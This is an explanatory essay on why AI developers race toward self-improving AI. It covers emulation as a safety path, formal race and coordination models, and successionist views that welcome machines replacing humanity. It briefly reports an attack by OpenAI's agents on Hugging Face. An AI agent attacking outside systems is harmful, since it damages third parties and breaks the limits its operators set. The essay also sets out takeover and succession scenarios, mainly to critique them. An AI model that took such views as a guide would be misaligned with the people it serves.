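Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares have lost confidence that people can solve alignment. According to MIRI's update, they think humanity should first make people more intelligent, for example through uploading, and then let those people work on alignment. This gives them a safety reason to build emulations, though they also want a worldwide halt to advanced AI to allow time for this work.

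The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Whole brain emulation*, lists considerations on both sides, adapted from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An emulation might inherit human motives, whereas nobody knows what goals an advanced AI would have. An emulation might be easier to understand, since people have long experience of understanding one another. Emulation would probably also give more warning, because researchers would emulate worms and other simple animals before people.

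Human motives are only somewhat reassuring, because people can be selfish and cruel, and few have ever had the power that a fast, copyable mind might have. In the comments on MIRI's update, one reader worried that even a very kind person, running for millions of subjective years at superhuman ability, might destroy everyone by accident. Another suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them slowly, so that none got far ahead of the rest. Each enhancement might also change the values that made the emulation seem safe, much as drugs can change a person's character.

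An emulation might have a familiar mind, but researchers would be unfamiliar with the mechanism behind it. They have spent years examining and testing language models from the inside. They would have had much less practice with an emulated brain, and they would not learn how it worked just by having a copy.

Emulation could also add a danger without removing the old one, because someone might still build a more capable AI afterwards. Let $e$ be the risk of catastrophe from introducing emulations and $b$ the remaining risk from AI once emulations exist. The total risk is

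$$1-(1-e)(1-b)$$

Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20% risk, and building emulations first carries a 10% risk. If the emulations then cut the AI risk to 5%, the total risk falls to 14.5%. If they only cut it to 15%, the total rises to 23.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that emulations would have to make AI much safer to justify their own risk.

### Part of a brain could be worse than none

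Some people who worry about AI would welcome a faithful human emulation but oppose the research needed to build one. They expect researchers to be able to emulate parts of the brain, and to know the rules by which neurons learn, long before they can emulate the whole. An AI company could then build those rules into its own systems without copying anything that makes a person kind or trustworthy.

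The research might produce a capable mind with human values if it succeeds completely, and would waste some money if it fails completely. But if it only partly succeeds, which is the most likely outcome for a difficult project, it could speed up the AI it was meant to protect people from. Suppose a programme has a 5% chance of full success and a 60% chance of getting only far enough to help AI developers. For the programme to be worthwhile, the benefit of full success would have to be more than twelve times as large as the harm of partial success.

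Taking shortcuts makes this worse. Where researchers can't measure how a group of neurons works, they may train an artificial network to do the same job. The result can be capable without being human in the ways that matter for safety, and the more gaps researchers fill this way, the less reason they have to trust the emulation's values. They could avoid revealing the brain's learning rules by leaving learning out, but an emulation that can't form new memories would be little help in solving alignment. They could also work in secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide for the years it would take.

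So far, neuroscience has given AI developers little help of this kind, as IARPA found with its map of mouse cortex. Opponents of emulation reply that neuroscience hasn't got far enough yet. A project that came close to emulating a person would produce far more knowledge, and there is already demand for it. The company Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm.

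The objection is weaker against connectomics, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how connections change with experience and so reveals less about learning. The researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that connectomics looks good for AI safety, and even some opponents of emulation partly agree. But anyone who wants a working emulation will eventually need the learning rules as well as the wiring diagram.

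The objection is also weaker because emulation research is so small that it probably hardly affects AI. One informal estimate from 2026 is that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. But a human emulation will probably arrive after AGI, which weakens the case for building one. A commenter on MIRI's update pointed to two prediction markets. Traders in one ranked uploading as the most likely way for AI to turn out well, but those in the other thought it very unlikely to arrive before AGI. The commenter still wanted to start training researchers now, so they could use a temporary halt to AI if governments agreed on one.

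### What would the money buy?

The 2026 estimate also puts a rough value on spending $100 million on emulation before AGI arrives. It focuses on a future in which governments halt AI just after AGI and use the pause to build emulations, which might take 12 months with AI's help. The earlier spending would save only about nine days, because AI could quickly redo most of the work. The time saved would matter only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready.

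Let $T$ be the 12 months, $\Delta$ the time saved and $h$ the monthly rate at which halts collapse. The chance that the money makes the difference is about

$$\Delta\, h\, e^{-hT}$$

If the halt is very stable, the emulations arrive in time anyway, and if it is very fragile, they arrive too late either way. The chance is greatest when $h = 1/T$, which gives

$$\frac{\Delta}{eT} = \frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.9\%$$

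The estimate uses 0.3%, because the timing is unlikely to work out so well. It puts the chance that emulations would be useful and that governments would also agree to a halt at 1%. In that case, having emulations in time would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Altogether, the $100 million lowers the risk by

$$0.3\% \times 1\% \times 10\% = 0.0003\%$$

or three in a million. Larger investments bring sharply diminishing returns.

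| Investment | Time saved | Reduction in risk | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 1.5 in a million | about $830 |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 3 in a million | about $4,200 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 5 in a million | about $25,000 |

The last column is a further calculation, which assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive and leaves out future generations. The satirical post about grey goo cites $3,000 as the cost of saving a life through ordinary charity. A small investment in emulation could therefore compete with charity, but a very large one probably couldn't. All of these figures depend on guesses. If the chance of a useful halt were 10% instead of 1%, every investment would look ten times better.

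The table also leaves out the harm from partial emulations. In the estimate, that harm is small because $100 million would speed up AI by only a day. But the benefit is also tiny, so the $100 million would do more harm than good if getting advanced AI one day earlier raised the risk of catastrophe by more than three in a million.

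## Why do developers go on building what they fear?

In September 2026 the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told reporters that self-improving AI was probably the worst idea in human history. "And yes, they're doing it," he added, according to ABC News. Some of the people doing it are also worried. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, warned that AI's abilities might soon grow faster than anyone could understand or control them. OpenAI and Anthropic both went on building, although Fortune (2026) lists among the signatories Pachocki of OpenAI and, from Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders.

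Pachocki's explanation is still the bluntest. He says RSI is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it concentrated on that, but RSI and automated alignment research seem more urgent. The company reasoned similarly around 2017, when it decided it needed far more computing power to stay at the frontier and have some influence over how AGI affected the world.

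Both decisions depend on the assumption that OpenAI has to be at the frontier. If it were content to be a year behind, it could let others try RSI first. The question is why falling behind seems worse to these companies than going ahead with something they fear.

### Reluctance and prevention

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers concluded that the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion would likely involve motivation rather than ability. People might not want to build the necessary machines, or somebody might stop them, for example by law or by force.

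Competition weakens both reluctance and prevention. Reluctance stops a technology only if nearly everyone who could build it is reluctant, because one keen developer is enough to get it built and gives the others a reason to join in. A government with the power to prevent the work may not want to use it if it fears a foreign rival. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop such work, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

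Events in 2026 fit this quite well. Pachocki and Amodei are both reluctant, at least about the speed, but this has not stopped their companies. According to Quartz, Amodei argued in a January essay that the prize is too attractive for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it down. That leaves prevention to people outside the race, but governments have their own reasons to want a lead. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown.

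### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competition would push developers to take risks. Their model has the following parts:

- There are $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability $c$, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and $\mu$.
- Each team chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
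- The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.
- A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works. The number $e$ is the teams' enmity. At $e=1$, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A high $\mu$ means that skill matters a lot, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

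Take first a race in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than watching a rival win, so the team gains $se\varepsilon/\mu$. But it would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now $\varepsilon$ more likely to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

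$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, they take every precaution.

Suppose two teams race with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, both starting at a safety level of 0.8. If one of them cuts to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.008. It loses 0.005 from the extra risk, so it makes the cut. Its rival makes the same calculation and follows. They keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain from a further cut equals the loss, and the race then has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

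This leaves both teams worse off. If both took every precaution, each would win half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. At a safety level of 0.5, each can expect only 0.25. But full safety isn't stable, because a team whose rival takes every precaution does best by lowering its own safety level to about 0.82. It then wins two races in three, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.54.

The table gives the chance of disaster for this race and some variations on it, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

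| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e=1$, $\mu=1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the enmity ($e=0.5$) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters more ($\mu=4$) | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower that enmity by sharing discoveries or merging.

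Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when all the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity between teams, $e$, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. With two teams and $\mu=1$, the average lead is one third, so at full enmity the average safety level is also one third.

This is relevant to the figures that AI companies now publish about themselves. In September Anthropic announced that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision, and encouraged its competitors to release similar figures. If those figures showed that the race was close, the model would predict that every team would take less care. But the model covers only what teams know about each other's capabilities. Teams in it cannot promise to be careful, check whether a rival has been careful, or decline to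 race. A developer might reasonably object that whether to race is the choice it most needs help with.

### "If we don't, someone worse will"

Enmity in the model need not be selfish. A team might dread a rival's success because it thinks the rival would be careless or tyrannical. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he added, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that a company that builds AI carefully could make the total risk lower than it would be without that company.

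For that to be true, somebody has to be going to build the technology anyway, the company has to be safer than whoever that is, and its arrival must not speed up the race so much that it cancels the benefit. Let $q$ be the chance that others would build powerful AI without the company, and $r_w$ the risk of catastrophe if they do. If the company joins, it gets there first with probability $p$, and the risk in that case is $r_b$. It also adds a risk $a$ by making everyone hurry. Joining reduces the total risk only if

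$$p\,r_b + (1-p)\,r_w + a < q\,r_w$$

Put the risk from the others at 20%, the risk from the careful company at 10% and its chance of getting there first at 30%. If the others are certain to build AI and the company doesn't speed them up, joining lowers the risk from 20% to 17%. That is a modest gain, and it is easy to lose. If there were a one-in-four chance that nobody else would build it, staying out would mean a risk of 15%, so joining would raise it. The same goes if the extra hurry adds more than three percentage points. (All of these figures are made up.)

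By 2026, if one developer had stopped, the others would almost certainly have gone ahead. Amodei refers to a sizable number of actors who can build powerful AI. But companies have also helped to make the race look unstoppable. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out the day after attending Trump's inauguration. It read "America Must Win the AI War". A president who believed that would have less reason to seek a truce. Wang later co-wrote the paper on mutual sabotage that opposes racing.

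Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company is really safer, and each company is obviously biased about itself. OpenAI reasoned in 2017 partly that it should be in a position to influence AGI, which is close to what Amodei says about Anthropic, but they can't both be the safer one. Amodei cites Anthropic's record, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he acknowledges that Anthropic has had less severe incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

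Amodei concedes the most about the effect on speed. He wants a "race to the top", in which a company shows that safer practices are possible and others copy them. One way he encourages this is by asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. In the example above, if copying cut the others' risk from 20% to 18%, joining would lower the total risk to 15.6%.

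Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A careful company in third place might therefore get some of the good effects while accelerating the field less. It would have less influence, and perhaps less revenue to spend on research, but Amodei does not show that the leader's extra influence outweighs the extra acceleration.

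Employees face the same argument on a smaller scale. A researcher who leaves a frontier developer might be replaced by someone who cares less about safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that one Anthropic researcher left anyway in September, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Within days, the heads of the main companies publicly agreed that AI should slow down. The resignation may not have caused that, but a public warning could have affected the whole industry, while replacing one researcher probably made little difference to Anthropic's safety.

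### Would they stop if the others did?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the developers' position by its usual name, a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. An assurance game looks almost the same to an outsider, but each side would rather stop if it could be sure that the other would stop too. The table shows one company's payoffs in each game, with higher numbers being better for that company.

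| The company | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Stops | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Stops | Races | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is whether the company would rather win alone or stop along with its rivals. The two-team race above is a prisoner's dilemma, because a team gains by cutting safety even when its rival is perfectly careful.

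In an assurance game everything depends on trust. If the company thinks its rival will stop with probability $p$, stopping is the better choice when

$$4p + 1(1-p) > 3p + 2(1-p)$$

which is true when $p$ is above 50%. If being left behind would be a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1, the company has to be more than 87.5% sure. Two companies that both wanted to stop could therefore go on racing for years out of doubt about each other.

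The remedy depends on which game the developers are in. Good inspections could be enough to end a race between companies that want to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if somebody also punishes whoever cheats.

Much of what developers said in 2026 sounds like a description of an assurance game. *Pacing the Frontier* says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The Decoder stresses that the signatories asked only for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help create common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Such knowledge helps in an assurance game, because a company that learns its rivals' scientists also want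 to be able to slow down has more reason to expect those rivals to stop. It would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by continuing whatever its rivals do.

In June Anthropic said it expects it would join a joint pause, but it set demanding conditions. For a pause to be meaningful, according to Anthropic, several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would need to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Rival companies find training runs as hard to detect as rival governments do, and Anthropic points out that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build.

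In the same discussion, though, it calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever carries on could inherit the lead. That describes a prisoner's dilemma. The two statements are consistent if developers have different preferences. Anthropic might prefer a joint pause to winning alone and still believe that at least one rival does not. A single such rival would be enough to keep everyone racing, and it would have good reason to pretend that it wanted a pause. Elon Musk's preference, for instance, is hard to determine. He said in March that people were gradually getting "less and less in the loop" in improving his company's Grok models, and in September he responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down.

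Self-improvement makes cheating more tempting because it would lengthen a company's short lead, as it would a country's. This is a good argument for a speed limit even where a full stop is impossible, because a cheat has less to gain when most developers obey a limit. Amodei, on a related point, thinks rival countries would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side with a deterrent.

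### What happened when they agreed

The companies came closest to testing each other's intentions on 12 September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours of the publication of Amodei's essay, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. Such evaluators could give each company the confidence in its rivals that cooperation in an assurance game requires.

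Slowing down together is harder, partly for legal reasons. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Altman thinks OpenAI can start on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

The companies also mean something fairly mild by slowing down. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the July statement, said most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. His position is less favorable to a pause than Anthropic's statement in June that the world should have the option of a temporary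 one.

At the end of November Anthropic went a little further alone. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither game predicts this, since a developer that stops alone gets the worst outcome in both. The most likely explanation is that a short delay does Anthropic little harm. Its researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, and its share price rose by about 8% on the news.

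The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is probably the best available measure of competitive pressure on Anthropic. If Amodei is sincere about the longer period, it is roughly what he thinks safety requires, and 14 days is how long he thinks Anthropic can wait while its rivals don't have to.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer pitifully small. He had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei's first essay proposed slowing to 50. After the second essay, he changed that to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full RSI from dangerously capable AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, whereas Amodei himself has said that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly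 reduce the risk. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, although the real delay would be shorter because work with older models would continue.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic called for brakes on AI development while it was a front-runner. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf does not think the industry should police itself. Whether or not the warnings also work as marketing, even a sincere one could lead to rules that suit the company giving it.

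The sharpest version of this charge comes from China. Huxiu's commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We Must Not Be Scared by Silicon Valley's 'AI Braking' Talk", 2026) argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down. In its view, international coordination, outside audits and compulsory standards turn the leaders' current position into law. The commentary also attacks Pachocki for arguing both that OpenAI needs to train smarter models quickly and that everyone should slow down, and predicts that only the first will happen.

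Amodei's words partly support the charge. He writes that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while asking it to cooperate. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI. A Chinese developer could fairly conclude that the plan would keep it in second place. Because stopping together would preserve the current order, the situation may well be an assurance game for the leader but could be a prisoner's dilemma for the follower.

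Developers could design a slowdown that let companies that are behind catch up. If a company is six months behind and everyone halves their speed, it will need a year to reach the leader's present position. If everyone can instead advance at full speed but must stop at a fixed level of capability, the company will catch up with the leader. But a leader that considers itself the most careful developer has a reason to resist such a design. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

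Anthropic's 14-day wait would slightly help companies whose models are behind the leader's, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. Those companies could adopt the same rule and never have to wait.

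## How much do curiosity, prestige and belief in a successor to humanity matter?

Competition can keep a developer in the race, but it can't explain why people started the work before there was a race. Geoffrey Hinton began studying artificial neural networks in the 1970s, when most AI researchers considered them a dead end, because he wanted to know how the brain works. He left Google in 2023 to warn about where the research was leading, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Fortune (2024) compared him to Prometheus and Cassandra.

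### "Technically sweet"

When people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to say that if you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. He was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Hinton no longer says this, according to the New York Times article quoted in *‘The Godfather of AI’ Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*. In the full remark, reprinted in NextDraft's *Sweet Surrender*, Oppenheimer added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have achieved technical success.

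Oppenheimer said this in 1954, at a hearing on his security clearance. In 1949, when nobody had a design likely to work, he had opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. His opposition faded in 1951, after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work. The elegance of their design apparently weakened his objections, though the Korean War had also begun in the meantime.

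Hinton was just as frank in 2015. The New Yorker reported that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was still doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Few people would invent such an unflattering reason, so it is better evidence of curiosity than a mission statement would be. In 2023 he gave a different reason, which he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

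Some people now working on self-improving AI sound like the younger Hinton. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has studied the subject for more than three decades, has long said that his main goal since his teens has been to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. He told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power. He expects that robots will eventually build more robots, in what he calls a "civilization of machines".

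Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, told Schlak that the algorithms he works on behave like scientists. They look at the data, check a hypothesis and choose the next experiment. Curiosity is an odd motive for building such a system, because it would take over the part of research that curious people enjoy most. Clune gives self-improving AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. Investors have put more than $650 million into the company, presumably for reasons other than curiosity.

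One way to measure scientists' curiosity is by how much pay they will give up to pursue it. The economist Scott Stern compared job offers that the same young biologists had received, and found that employers who let them do and publish their own research paid roughly 25% less. AI researchers seldom have to choose between interesting work and high pay, because the companies with the most interesting problems also pay extremely well. Nobody can tell from their careers how much they are drawn by the problems and how much by the salary. Curiosity is easier to see in brain emulation, where the pay is ordinary and a product is decades away.

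### The reward for coming first

Scientists earn credit mainly by being first. The sociologist Robert Merton described this in 1957, drawing on the many bitter disputes over who discovered something first, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over calculus.

Scientists get most of the credit for a discovery by making it first, which gives them a reason to hurry that has little to do with how urgently anyone needs the result. Suppose that one laboratory is about to make a discovery that another would make three months later. The first laboratory's work gives the world the discovery only three months sooner, but the laboratory gets nearly all of the credit. If it ran a four-month safety test before announcing its result, the second laboratory would announce first and take the credit, and the world would wait only three extra months.

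Second place still has value. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied laboratories that raced to work out the structure of the same protein. The losers' papers received about a fifth fewer citations and were less likely to appear in a leading journal. Scientists they surveyed expected a larger penalty. If AI researchers make the same mistake, the wish to be first will push them harder than the real rewards justify.

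Schmidhuber's career shows how much credit can matter even to somebody with a secure position. He has argued for years that Hinton and other prizewinners failed to acknowledge earlier work, including his own. Credit would matter even more for self-improving AI, because if it were the last invention people needed to make, as Good suggested, it would also be the last one a person could take credit for.

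Status among colleagues matters too, and in Silicon Valley it currently favours builders. Qureshi, summarising an interview for 80,000 Hours, reports the guest's view that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there. In the guest's account, people gain status by starting something disruptive, such as Mechanize, and advertising that it will replace all human labour. In that setting, caution may hurt an engineer's reputation more than their pay. This is one person's reading, though, and Hinton's reputation has survived his warnings very well.

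### Machines as heirs

Besides wanting to be the first to build a superior mind, a few people want it to succeed humanity. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for this in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that culture already does more than genes to shape each generation, and that machines could carry culture forward without human bodies. They would also redesign themselves much faster than humans evolve. Moravec wanted people to think of these machines as their children. People would benefit from their work for a while and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". But he also described how some people might instead join the machines by uploading their minds.

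Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who tried to build artificial brains, expected a much less peaceful succession. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next step in evolution, while "Terrans" would try to stop them because artilects might exterminate people. The resulting war could kill billions. De Garis accepted this danger and counted himself a Cosmist, which makes him unusual even among enthusiasts. He thought that never building artilects would be a greater tragedy.

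Richard Sutton is the most eminent current advocate. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning. In an interview with Patel, Sutton gave four premises:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
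4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to people augmented with AI, is inevitable. His fourth premise looks weakest. The most intelligent people don't usually run countries, and an AI could be far more intelligent than its owner without wanting to own anything. Sutton could reply that a small advantage adds up over centuries, and that only some AIs would need to want ownership.

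Even if all four premises are true, they give nobody a reason to help. If succession is going to happen anyway, a researcher could sensibly spend the time on something else. Sutton's reason for enthusiasm is a separate argument about cosmic history. The universe began with dust, which formed stars, then planets, then life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas machines could design other machines they do understand. Sutton thinks people should be "proud" of starting this transition.

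Today's AI fits that story badly. Developers train their models rather than designing them part by part, and they can't fully explain how the results work. In this respect a language model is more like a child than a building, so the first successors might not belong to Sutton's "age of design".

### Would people have to agree?

Patel accepts Sutton's four premises but doesn't share his optimism. He points out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation of Nazis just because they were descendants. He wants AI developers to act somewhat like parents, who can leave a child free to choose a career and still try to raise an honest adult. Sutton doubts that there are universal values to teach, and thinks it is rather aggressive to insist that the distant future go the way one wants.

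But Sutton also concedes that any change should be voluntary rather than "imposed on people", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that humanity's replacement is inevitable. A person can consent to their own brain implant but not to the replacement of eight billion others, and if that replacement will happen whatever those people say, their refusal makes no difference. Sam Altman expressed this complaint in 2016, in a remark that *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) uses as an epigraph. He said that if he weren't involved, he would ask why these people "get to decide what happens to me". He was explaining a plan, never carried out, to let people around the world elect representatives to a governing board for OpenAI.

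Some defenders of a gradual handover compare humanity with the aristocracy, which lost power during the industrial revolution while many of its members went on living well. Few people today think the aristocracy should have kept its power. The comparison supports a handover only if the machines matter morally, as the factory workers and merchants did. If machines feel nothing, which is still an open question, a universe full of them might contain great achievements but nobody to enjoy them.

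A believer in succession could respond to this uncertainty by waiting. Suppose the successors could flourish for a billion years. A century spent finding out whether they would be conscious, and what they would value, would use up only

$$\frac{100}{10^9} = 10^{-7}$$

of that time. The wait would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than one in ten million. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, about settling space, for putting safety ahead of speed. So caring about machine minds is not by itself a reason to hurry. It becomes one only for somebody who expects a worse successor to arrive in the meantime, or who wants to see the transition personally.

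The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants developers to aim for a successor to humanity so wise that people would "gladly prefer" it to determine the future of life. This at least gives the people being replaced a say, though they might disagree about what counts as wise. An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society describes a symposium he held in a $30 million mansion. At another of his gatherings, the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

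### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Hardly anyone who has run a leading AI company has publicly welcomed the end of humanity. The best-known possible exception is Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, but the story comes largely from Elon Musk, who told it under oath in April 2026 during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived and called him a "speciesist". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains that the word meant Musk cared more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. Musk said OpenAI existed because of that insult.

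The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called this Musk's "version" of the founding. He was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its original mission, so it helped his case to say that his fear for humanity had led to the company's founding. Accounts also differ on the date of the argument. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans*, drawing on the New York Times, places it at Musk's birthday party in 2015, while *The control key* (2023) describes one at his party in 2013. The two men may have had the argument more than once.

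The substance of Musk's account has some independent support. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Musk and Page argue, wrote in *Life 3.0* that Page considered digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* repeats those words from a Wall Street Journal essay. According to Tegmark, Page also thought that setting digital minds free would almost certainly turn out well. That is more hopeful than being content to see everyone die, so Musk may have exaggerated Page's view, or Page may have said different things at different times.

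The journalist David A. Price, who wrote the essay, calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". He was used to optimists, who expect developers to align AI with human interests, and doomers, who want to stop AI. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Price was surprised to find a third group, who wondered why people were so concerned. He thinks few people hold this view, but that some of them are influential.

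Musk now sounds less certain. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Torres reports that many readers took the post as support for replacing humanity. The post could also be a joke, or a guess about how history will look. Whatever he meant, xAI has kept building, as it did when he was mainly warning about the danger.

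### Is it a religion?

Several scholars thought the hopes of Moravec and de Garis resembled religious ones. The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), traced them to medieval monks who thought the useful arts could help restore the perfection Adam lost in the Fall. Noble found the same longing among the engineers of atomic weapons, spaceflight, AI and genetic engineering. On this reading, an AI researcher who wants to free the mind from the body is continuing an old Christian project, perhaps without knowing it.

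In his work on what he called "Apocalyptic AI", Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. Those writers felt alienated from a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil also find the present body inadequate and expect a new world soon, but they expect computers and evolution to bring it about. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, cites Geraci's description of their future as a "fantastic paradise". Geraci also suggested prestige and money as motives, since popular books that make such promises can help a field gain both.

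A resemblance to religion doesn't show that a prediction is false. Supporters of vaccination promised that it would end smallpox, an ancient plague, and it did. The comparison is more useful for spotting people who have stopped responding to evidence. Someone who keeps predicting the same paradise and changes only the date, rather than revising the forecast when a method fails, looks like one of them. Science fiction may also be a more direct influence than medieval theology. Axios (2026) reported in February that an ideological vision of AI with roots in science fiction had "gripped" the tech sector.

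### The TESCREAL thesis

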